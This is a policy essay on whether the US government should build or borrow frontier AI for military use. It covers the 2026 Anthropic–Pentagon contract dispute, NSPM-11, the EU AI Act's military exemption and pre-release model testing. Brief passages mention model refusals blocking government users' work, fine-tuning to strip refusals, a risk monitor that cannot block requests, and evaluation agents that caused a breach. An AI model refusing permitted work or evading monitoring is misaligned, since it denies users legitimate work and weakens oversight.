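As recently as 2019, the government was in a strong position to develop AI itself. Two Energy Department machines, Summit and Sierra, were among the largest AI supercomputers in the world. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that companies' share of the world's AI supercomputer performance rose from under 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent.

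As of March 2025, the largest known public machine was El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which had 22 percent of the performance of the largest known company machine, xAI's Colossus. El Capitan's main job is simulating nuclear weapons, so the weapons program already had the government's best AI computer. The performance of the leading public machines had been growing 1.9-fold a year and that of the leading company machines 2.7-fold, so the ratio between them was growing by about 40 percent a year.

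The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputers, so the exact shares are uncertain. The true private share is probably higher, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do. Epoch AI estimates from chip sales that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

A developer does not have to own its chips, though. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies. A government could do the same. Epoch AI also finds that the leading developers leave much of the world's AI compute to others. A shortage of government machines would therefore slow a government developer but not necessarily stop it.

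The situation with money is similar. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the capital spending that four companies planned for 2026. The federal research figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). The defense total comes from the *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) of the Department of War (the Defense Department's secondary name).

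| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Planned capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 | $720–740 billion |
| All federal research and development, fiscal 2025 (estimate) | $192 billion |
| All federal research and development, fiscal 2026 (request) | $181 billion |
| Defense research and development within that request | $113 billion |
| Whole defense budget, fiscal 2027 (request) | $1,450 billion |

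The four companies were planning to spend nearly four times as much as the government spends on research of every kind. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that this is nearly three times what they spent two years earlier. Some of this spending has little to do with AI. About a third of Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter, for example, went outside its cloud division.

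The United States could afford to compete, since the defense request is about twice the four companies' planned spending. But the Pentagon has asked for far less for AI. FedScoop reports a $29.5 billion plan for fiscal 2027, called the AI Arsenal, to build "government-owned AI infrastructure". The four companies spend that much every 13 days at their third-quarter pace. Congress had not passed the year's defense appropriations as of summer 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

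Staff may be harder to obtain than money. The government has plenty of scientists, including about 15,000 at the national laboratories according to OpenAI, but most people who have trained frontier models work at the companies that build them. Stanford University's AI Index found that about 71 percent of new AI PhDs from North American universities took jobs in industry in 2022, and 20 percent in academia. A government laboratory could offer researchers secret and unusual problems, but it would struggle to match the companies' pay or supply of chips.

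### Proposals for a government-built model

In November 2024, the U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program to develop artificial general intelligence (AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work). The program would be modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies and to give the project priority for supplies. Private companies would therefore have done much of the building even under this proposal.

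A government project could keep the weights on a guarded site, hire only people with security clearances, and hold back a dangerous model without losing customers. Officials would also know how the model was trained without relying on a company to tell them. If the project made only military models, ownership would again show which work was military.

The historical comparison is weak, though. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable noted that the government led the nuclear program throughout, while companies fund AI research and direct it toward commercial uses. The Federation puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at under $50 billion and investment in AI data centers at over $400 billion. Atomic energy also had no commercial market in 1942, whereas hospitals and banks already buy AI. A government AI project would start years behind an existing industry and compete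 with it for chips and engineers.

The Genesis Mission is the government program that most resembles these proposals, but it has a different aim. The Department of Energy, which leads the mission, wants to double the productivity and influence of American research within ten years (Department of Energy, 2025). President Trump launched it on November 24, 2025, with the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), which calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Members of the administration also compared its scale to the Apollo program (McKenzie, 2025).

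The order directs the department to connect its supercomputers, secure cloud services and scientific data in a single platform. Researchers would use it to run AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments, and to train models for specific scientific fields, including biotechnology, semiconductors, and nuclear fission and fusion. These models could be very useful, but the program is not designed to produce a general model that competes with Claude or GPT. The order also makes much of the work subject to available appropriations, so its scale depends on Congress.

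The Energy Department's Genesis Mission also combines civilian research with weapons work, as ERDA did when it kept the weapons program in 1975. The mission's computing system is called the American Science and Security Platform, and the participants include universities, companies and national security sites.

### A commercial model at a weapons laboratory

A government can also run a finished commercial model on its own computers. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in January that it would install one of OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer and move the machine to a classified network. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reports that Microsoft took part in the deal and that OpenAI presented it as support for American leadership.

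By August, Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model. The three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine. Their work on it includes studying how plutonium ages, which affects the reliability of old warheads, and developing safeguards against biological threats. OpenAI had released o3 to paying ChatGPT users in April, and Los Alamos mentioned no special military version.

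Venado is another example of how easily AI equipment can be switched from civilian to national security use. In its first year, scientists used it for research on materials, disease treatment and the electricity grid. The laboratory then moved it to the classified network for national security work. It kept the same chips and had to change only the connections and the list of users.

Under this arrangement, researchers can give the model secret data without sending it to a company's servers. OpenAI also cannot cut off a copy running on a separate government network the way Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos in June 2026. But this isolation also weakens the company's safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI catch some misuse by reviewing traffic or account activity, which they cannot do on a classified network unless the government lets their cleared staff in. Without that access, the laboratory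 has to supervise its own users.

To stay near the frontier, Los Alamos has to keep getting new models from companies, because building a model takes far more computing power than running one. Its Venado supercomputer has 2,560 of the combined processors that do its AI work. If each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, Venado would take about three years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a size the largest commercial runs have probably already passed. The finished model would be badly out of date.

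### The policy of June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) made this kind of borrowing general policy on June 5. In it, President Trump told the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies to work closely with industry and give their staff the best frontier models "without delay". They are to adapt commercial or open-source AI first. If security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable, they may customize one or develop their own.

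Trump also gave agencies 120 days to change their purchasing rules so they could adopt new models quickly from several vendors. The stated aim was to close "the capability gap between what is available to the public" and what national security staff have. In the early nuclear program, the government had the advanced technology and decided how much of it to give to industry, but by 2026 the White House was worried that national security staff might have worse models than the public.

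Other parts of the memorandum would strengthen the government's capacity. Officials were to plan high-security AI computing sites and a test range, start a reserve of outside AI experts for agencies to call on, and use special hiring and pay rules to recruit more staff. They were also to help willing companies protect their most advanced technology, including by vetting employees and securing data centers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats this help as supporting Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed three days earlier.

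The Pentagon's AI Arsenal plan fits the same policy. According to DefenseScoop, it would replace scattered clusters of chips with hardened data centers approved for highly classified work. The government would own the buildings and the chips, but the models running on them could still come from private companies. FedScoop reports that the Pentagon is also hurrying to bring commercial models into its battle management, threat analysis and supply chains.

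### Hiring a contractor or forcing a company

A middle course is a contractor-run laboratory, where the government could own a secure data center and the weights produced there, and pay a company to supply the researchers. This would avoid civil service pay limits and bring in people who had already trained frontier models. The nuclear laboratories have worked this way for more than eighty years, so the legal arrangements and oversight practices already exist.

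Unlike DuPont, which had no civilian market for plutonium, an AI contractor would have a commercial product based on nearly the same technology as its government work. A company that found a better training method on a government site would want to use it in its public model, and the government would want the company's latest commercial methods in its own. Rules could forbid one or both transfers, but researchers cannot easily forget what they learned on the other project. Using separate staff would reduce the leakage, but the government would lose much of the benefit of hiring that company.

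If companies refused to cooperate, the government could try to compel them. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense and require companies to fill defense orders ahead of others. That power would help the government get chips and data center space. Microsoft's finance chief said in October 2026 that the company still had more demand than it could supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

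It is much less clear that the Act would let the President make a company train a new model or hand over its weights for good. Putting an order at the front of the queue is a familiar use of the law, but those demands would come closer to taking over part of the business. When President Truman seized steel mills in 1952 to keep them running during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress.

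Congress could nationalize the leading developers, but the government would have to pay the owners fair compensation. Chittum reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $500 billion in market value in one day in October, a fall of almost 13 percent. That implies a value of about $3.8 trillion before the fall, more than twice the defense request for fiscal 2027. Buying only the AI division would cost less, but the division depends on Alphabet's chips and data centers. Key staff could also resign, since nationalizing a company does not compel its employees to stay.

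Nationalization would also fail to separate civilian from military work. If the government owned every frontier model, it would own the ones that hospitals and banks use too, so government ownership would no longer distinguish military work from civilian work. The AEC similarly once owned both bomb material and reactor fuel.

### Repeating the civilian effort or starting from its product

For ownership to separate civilian from weapons work, then, the government would need its own frontier model alongside the private ones. It could train that model from scratch or start with a commercial one, but each choice undermines the separation in a different way.

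A model trained from scratch would have to learn the same language, mathematics, programming and general science as a civilian model before it could help plan an air campaign or analyze intercepted messages. Secret military documents might add important knowledge, but they could not replace the huge amount of ordinary text and exercises that gives a model its general skill. The government would pay to repeat most of the commercial training effort and would get another general model, as suitable for a hospital as for an army.

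A government developer would also have to keep repeating the effort. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 twice in the five months after its release. If the government developer matched the frontier once and then fell a year behind, its users would ask for the commercial product, and under NSPM-11 their agencies are supposed to provide it.

One good argument for duplication is that if every agency depends on the same few commercial models, a hidden flaw or deliberate sabotage in one of them could affect many agencies at once. An independently trained government model would give them a fallback, even if it were somewhat weaker. NSPM-11 addresses part of this risk more cheaply by telling agencies to buy from several vendors. That helps if one company's model fails or becomes unavailable, but it helps less if the vendors' models share a weakness because they were trained on similar data with similar methods.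 A separate model might be worth its cost for a few systems where failure would be catastrophic, but it would be hard to justify for logistics or routine analysis.

A government developer that starts from a commercial model avoids most of the expense, but civilian and military work then share everything up to the point where the government takes its copy. The enrichment plants also served both civilian and military programs, but a weapons program still had to enrich a utility's fuel much further before using it in a bomb. A commercial AI model, by contrast, can do a great deal of military work on the day the government receives it.

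### Keeping only the later stages apart

Supporters of separation can reply that a shared starting point need not matter much. Civilian and weapons programs shared enrichment plants and even reactors, but the government still kept bomb cores and warhead assembly separate from civilian work. It could do the same with the later stages of military AI.

Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, is one such stage. If the government fine-tuned a commercial model on classified intelligence reports, the new weights might reveal some of what was in those reports, so the government would have to keep the weights secret and on its own computers. The reports would stay in government libraries, as would any records of how the model performed in exercises or combat. Connecting the model to radar, drones or targeting software would be another such stage, and cleared staff would do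 it on equipment that no civilian customer buys.

This reply is sound and describes the most practical version of a government developer. The government would need enough engineers and secure computers to adapt each new commercial model, test the result and connect it to military equipment, but it would not need to outspend the technology industry. At this stage, owner, site and secrecy would again reinforce one another, as they did at Pantex.

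But the separable part may be a small share of what makes the model useful to the armed forces. The model may need only instructions and access to the right files to draft plans, translate documents, write software and search for flaws in an enemy's network. Special training can also lose its value quickly if a new commercial model outperforms the older one the military fine-tuned, much as Anthropic's general models beat the specialized protein models on virus shells. The agency would then have to repeat its special training on the newer model or give up that training.

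Location is also an unreliable marker of civilian use. An inspector who finds a model on a classified government network can reasonably assume that it is used there for national security work, but a defense contractor could be using the same model for military planning in a commercial data center. The government can protect its secret additions to the model, but the model's general abilities were developed outside government and remain available there.

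NSPM-11 accepts that private companies will go on developing most of the models the military uses. Trump told agencies to use "contractual clauses or other means" to keep those companies from disabling or changing a system that soldiers depend on. A company can also ask for clauses that limit what the military may do with its model.

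## Separating military from civilian use by contract and law

When soldiers and civilians use the same model from the same company, they can be separated only by what they do with it. A contract or a statute can set the permitted uses. The United States relies mostly on contracts, and in early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought publicly over the wording of one. The European Union has a statute, the AI Act, but it exempts military uses.

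### The contracts of 2025

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of the paperwork, much of it heavily redacted, which The Intercept sued to obtain. All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for work ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

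Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for the public but still set limits, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026, the Pentagon policy allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In lethal autonomous warfare, an AI system would pick a target, decide that it met the conditions for attack, and launch the strike itself.

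Anthropic's contract terms prohibited two military uses and permitted the others, including breaking into an enemy's network, so they did not separate military work from civilian work.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, so the other companies faced the same demand.

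For three months, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded emails and draft clauses. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, concludes from the emails that the underlying dispute was whether an AI company can bar the military from particular uses. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two sides expected the military to use Claude in much the same way in the near term but disagreed about who could change that later.

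On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

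The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the label and declared that no company that did business with the military could do any with Anthropic. His formal letter reached Anthropic on March 4. The same day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that "we are very close here".

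### Two statutes and two rulings

Congress let agencies exclude risky suppliers because it feared sabotage, such as malicious code hidden in a military computer. The Pentagon used two of the laws granting this power against Anthropic, which challenged them in separate courts on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26. The federal appeals court in Washington declined on April 8 to suspend Anthropic's designation as a risky supplier under the other law, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The courts also reached opposite results in their final rulings.

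| | District court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | A 2010 law on Defense Department purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage or interference counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| View of the risk | The government had no specific reason to expect sabotage | Claude's built-in restrictions might stop it from working as the military needed |
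| View of the motive | Punishment for public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |
| Outcome | For Anthropic on nearly all its claims | For the Pentagon, 2–1 |

By the time Lin ruled, the government had dropped its main original argument, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic had presented uncontradicted evidence that it cannot reach a copy of Claude once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it.

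The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied more on Claude's training. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the judges noted that these restrictions had more than once stopped work requested by government users. Lin discussed one such incident, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

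The appeals court also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract allowed the military to use Claude in a particular overseas operation. It found that the dispute had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. In Lin's milder account, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use in a conversation with a software vendor, but nobody at Anthropic tried to stop it, and before the label, Amodei told the department that the company had no objection.

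On this evidence, the Pentagon had reasonable grounds to change suppliers but weak grounds to treat Anthropic as a possible saboteur. The 2018 law's broader wording helps explain how the exclusion could still stand. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticizes the ruling for leaving contractors unsure what now counts as a supply chain risk. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

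### Where the dispute stands

The Pentagon began moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported that 90 percent of the work had moved by September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the rest would soon follow and that the department had begun deploying frontier models tuned for military use.

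Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed similar rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion under the 2018 law stands until the court grants the request, even though Lin struck down the other label.

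The litigation has also produced something close to a boundary based on purpose. MeriTalk explained after the two courts' first rulings, in March and April, that defense contractors may not use Claude for Pentagon work but may use it for other customers. An aerospace company could therefore use Claude to design an airliner but would need another model to design a fighter. Even this boundary had gaps. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

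### Who should decide on military uses

The government's best argument is about democratic control. Voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs an AI company, and Congress and the courts already limit what the armed forces may do. Someone has to interpret any additional limit in a contract, perhaps in the middle of a crisis, and no commander should have to call a company for an exception while missiles are in the air. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get one.

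Anthropic's best argument is that a model can perform badly at a lawful use, and that the developer knows more than the buyer about where its model fails. A helicopter maker can refuse to approve its aircraft for flying in icy conditions, whether or not doing so is legal. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI can do with information about Americans. For example, the government can lawfully buy a good deal of personal data, and a model can combine it at a scale that no team of analysts could match.

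These positions conflict less than the public statements suggested. The government can decide how its forces fight without having a right to every company's product, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Hegseth pointed out that the department had many other vendors, so Anthropic had no veto over military policy. If every frontier developer had insisted on the same limits, a few private companies would have been making rules that properly belong to Congress, but that had not happened as of February 2026.

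### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Under the extracts OpenAI published, the department may use its models for all lawful purposes, but may not let a model direct autonomous weapons on its own where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also kept its models in the cloud, where it can run its own safety systems, and arranged for staff with security clearances to stay involved.

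OpenAI's weapons clause covers nearly the same subject as Anthropic's, but its limit depends on rules that the Pentagon partly writes. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy on human control, the contract would permit more without being amended. Under Anthropic's wording, the Pentagon would have had to go back to Anthropic.

In an internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken a customer from his company. The value of those arrangements depends on what OpenAI's staff can see and whether they can stop anything. The Intercept has reported that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model designed to rarely refuse.

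xAI accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work in February 2026. Google reportedly agreed in April to "any lawful government purpose". Its contract reportedly also states that nobody should use the models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. That makes the statement closer to an expression of intent than to a limit Google could enforce.

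A contract that permits all lawful uses is only as restrictive as the law, and the best-known AI statute does not cover military use.

### How the EU AI Act treats military AI

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems insofar as people sell or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion applies whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work, and whether or not anyone modified the system first. It exists largely because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. According to the Act's preamble, defense also has its own rules under international law.

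The Act exempts military use, but the word "exclusively" in the exemption means that a developer selling one system to both an army and a hospital has to make it comply. Constantin's statement that the Act "excludes defence entirely" is therefore true of military use but too broad for the products that armies buy.

| Situation | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells a targeting system only to defense ministries | No |
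| A company sells the same planning assistant to armies and airlines | Yes, to the product, but not to an army's military use of it |
| An army adapts a civilian translation system for the battlefield | Not to the army's use |
| A police force starts using a surveillance system built for the military | Yes, and whoever puts it to police use must make sure it complies |
| A developer sells a general-purpose model to the public and also supplies it to an army | Yes, to the developer's duties for the model |

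Under the Act, a general-purpose model is one that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own systems. Since August 2025, developers of new ones have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must then reduce any risks found, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

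A developer that signs a military contract still has these duties because it is still selling the model to civilians. If European testing shows that a model can help design a pathogen, the finding also applies to a defense ministry's copy with the same weights. The Act therefore indirectly affects military AI that is built on civilian models.

The EU AI Act does not cover what the military adds to a model. It gives regulators no right to examine a ministry's fine-tuning, the connections it builds between the model and weapons, or its instructions to the model. Developers also cannot report incidents that a ministry never tells them about. The EU treaties also let member states withhold information if they believe disclosure would harm their essential security interests.

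A developer could also train a model for armed forces and offer it to no one else. The exclusion mentions AI systems but not models, so a lawyer could argue that the model duties still apply. But the same article leaves the member states' powers over national security untouched, and a regulator would probably not intervene. A frontier developer has little reason to try this, since it would give up the civilian customers who pay for most of the training.

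### Checking a declared purpose in nuclear work

Nuclear inspectors also start from a declaration, but they can compare it with physical evidence. In 1992, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The inspectors took samples and found that the plutonium came from several operations going back to 1989. They could show that the declaration was false without seeing North Korean documents or knowing the government's intentions.

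The nuclear rules also have a military exclusion. A state without nuclear weapons may take uranium out of inspection to fuel a submarine, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars it from having nuclear explosives but allows nuclear propulsion. The state must first make an arrangement with the IAEA. It must then keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and put the material back under inspection when it returns to peaceful use. The agency gets no classified details of the submarine. Australia and Brazil have opened talks with the agency about such arrangements.

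The AI Act does not require a European defense ministry to tell the regulator how many AI systems it has exempted, which models they use, or when one of them moves to the police. A register of this information would reveal little about operations, but an overseer could use it to see where to expect the boundary between military and civilian use. Its weakness is that a count could not expose a false entry, because copying a model does not use up any stock.

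### What an overseer of AI could check

Usage logs are the most direct evidence of purpose because they contain the users' requests and the model's answers. They would settle many simple cases, such as a civilian agency asking for bombing targets. But on classified systems, the customer holds the logs. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security users, has a monitor that records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company's limits on the Pentagon's use were "purely contractual" and that it had no technical way to enforce them.

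This evidence also showed that Anthropic couldn't sabotage an operation. But the isolation also means that the company can't tell whether the military is keeping its promises. If the Pentagon gave the company enough access to enforce the contract, some of the risk that Michael described would return.

Logs are also hard to interpret. A request to match names in two lists could come from a payroll office, a team hunting foreign spies or a program watching millions of Americans. An auditor would need to know where the lists came from and what happened to the results. Mass surveillance would show up as a pattern across many requests, each of which could look harmless.

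Inspectors could measure how much computing power was used without reading secret requests, but they would learn little. Suppose an agency gives a model a file of 2,000 tokens on each of 340 million Americans, or 680 billion tokens in total. If the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, and each parameter takes about two operations, the job takes about 1.4 × 10²³ operations. At the same assumed speed as before, a machine the size of Los Alamos's Venado would finish in about 37 hours. An inspector who saw only the workload would know only that the machine had been busy for that long.

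If the military runs its copies of a model only on its own network, and civilian accounts cannot reach that network, an auditor can confirm that military and civilian users are separated. But this separation does not show what the military uses the model for. An analyst on the military network may be translating a newspaper or choosing a target.

A developer could also train the model to refuse forbidden tasks. Because this training is part of the weights, it would still apply on a classified network, and it is the only one of these measures that works without an observer. But a user can hide the purpose of a request or split it into harmless pieces, and a government that holds the weights can fine-tune the model to remove the refusals. The D.C. Circuit also treated such built-in restrictions as part of the reason the Pentagon could exclude Claude, so a supplier that relies on them now risks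 losing the contract.

The remaining option is audits by people with security clearances, who could compare logs with written orders, interview operators and trace a sample of outputs to the decisions they influenced. This could work fairly well for a named use such as autonomous attack, because a weapon system has a design, test records and a chain of command that auditors can examine. It would work less well for surveillance, where the same database and model can serve both lawful and unlawful searches. In either case, the public would have to trust the auditors' conclusion without seeing the evidence.

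### Signs that a purpose boundary has failed

The earliest sign that the separation is weakening may be a change in the contract. When "all lawful uses" or a promise to follow department policy replaces a clause that forbids a particular use, the supplier has lost its own limit, even if nobody has yet used the system in a new way. Outsiders without a security clearance can sometimes see this change through published extracts or records requests like The Intercept's.

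Gaps in the records are another warning sign. If a server's hardware counters show ten million requests in a month and its log contains nine million, somebody should explain the missing million. It is also a warning sign when an agency starts deleting logs sooner or moves a project to a network that the auditors can't enter. In any of these cases, the auditors can no longer confirm that the boundary is being respected, but this doesn't prove misuse, because logging systems break and projects move for ordinary reasons.

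An overseer should also watch for civilian tools used for military work and military tools used for civilian work. A defense contractor might do Pentagon work through an ordinary commercial account, or a police force might use a system whose maker had declared it military and so never prepared the documents that the AI Act requires. The overseer should also check whether officials have made a few emergency exceptions routine by renewing them every month.

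It is also a bad sign when a supplier learns about a sensitive use from a newspaper or a subcontractor, because its formal reporting has evidently missed that use. Suppliers' silence should not reassure an overseer either. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment after the measures against Anthropic. If a large military program runs for years without any supplier questioning a use or any auditor recording a violation, the more likely explanation is that nobody is looking or nobody dares to ask.

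## Choosing who examines a model that both sides use

An audit of contracts shows how people use a model, but someone also has to test the model itself, preferably before its release. If a hospital and an air force run the same weights, the test results matter equally to both. In the United States, most of the agencies that share the job of testing also want to use, buy or promote the models.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

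President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), deals mainly with computer security. Section 2(d), for example, directed the Treasury Secretary to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm the flaws and help distribute repairs.

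In Section 3, Trump gave the job of examining models jointly to the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security. The Defense Department acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and networks and protects the government's secret systems. Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and private operators defend themselves. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency.

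Under Section 3(a), the agencies develop classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other Defense Department officials, but the list does not include Commerce. The tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help design a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold.

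Section 3(b) describes a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before the partners get access, not before the public release, so the government can have a new hacking tool a month before the power companies that may need to defend against it.

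Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. But the clause does not limit officials' powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Secretary used export law to restrict Fable and Mythos. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue to enforce Section 3(c).

The Congressional Research Service said the review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or 30 days was too short. It also warned that a government collection of sensitive model details would attract spies. The order provided no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

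### The unpublished framework

According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. On August 4, officials discussed the framework at the White House with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia.

Public knowledge of the framework comes from people who were briefed on it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that it covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they are state-of-the-art and present a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several agencies would run the review together. During the review, the model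 would stay in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the developer would limit its employees' use of it.

Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible, which shows them more accurately what customers will get but means they see a model late. A review in the last month before release does not prevent accidents during a developer's own testing. OpenAI researchers traced a breach of the AI company Hugging Face to agents that were evaluating an unreleased model in early May.

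Excluding open-weight models from the review is backward as a safety rule, because testing before release matters most for models that nobody can recall afterward. The exclusion makes some practical sense, since a voluntary American review has little to offer Moonshot or DeepSeek. But some American developers of open models fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved.

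There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, because developers could train their models to do well on published ones and an enemy could learn what the NSA considers dangerous. Those reasons don't apply to the definition of a covered model, the rules for choosing trusted partners or the process for challenging a decision. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right called for the framework to be published. It was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not even know whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

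The administration added another voluntary arrangement on September 29, when it announced a second executive order and an accord with the industry. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". As of early November, the administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies were policing themselves.

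### CAISI's agreements and its loss of ground

CAISI had been testing frontier models well before the order. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let it test their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in spring 2026, and that CAISI renegotiated the first two. Under all five agreements, CAISI can evaluate a model before and after its public release and do related research with the company. It cannot force a company to hand over a model, nor can it block a release.

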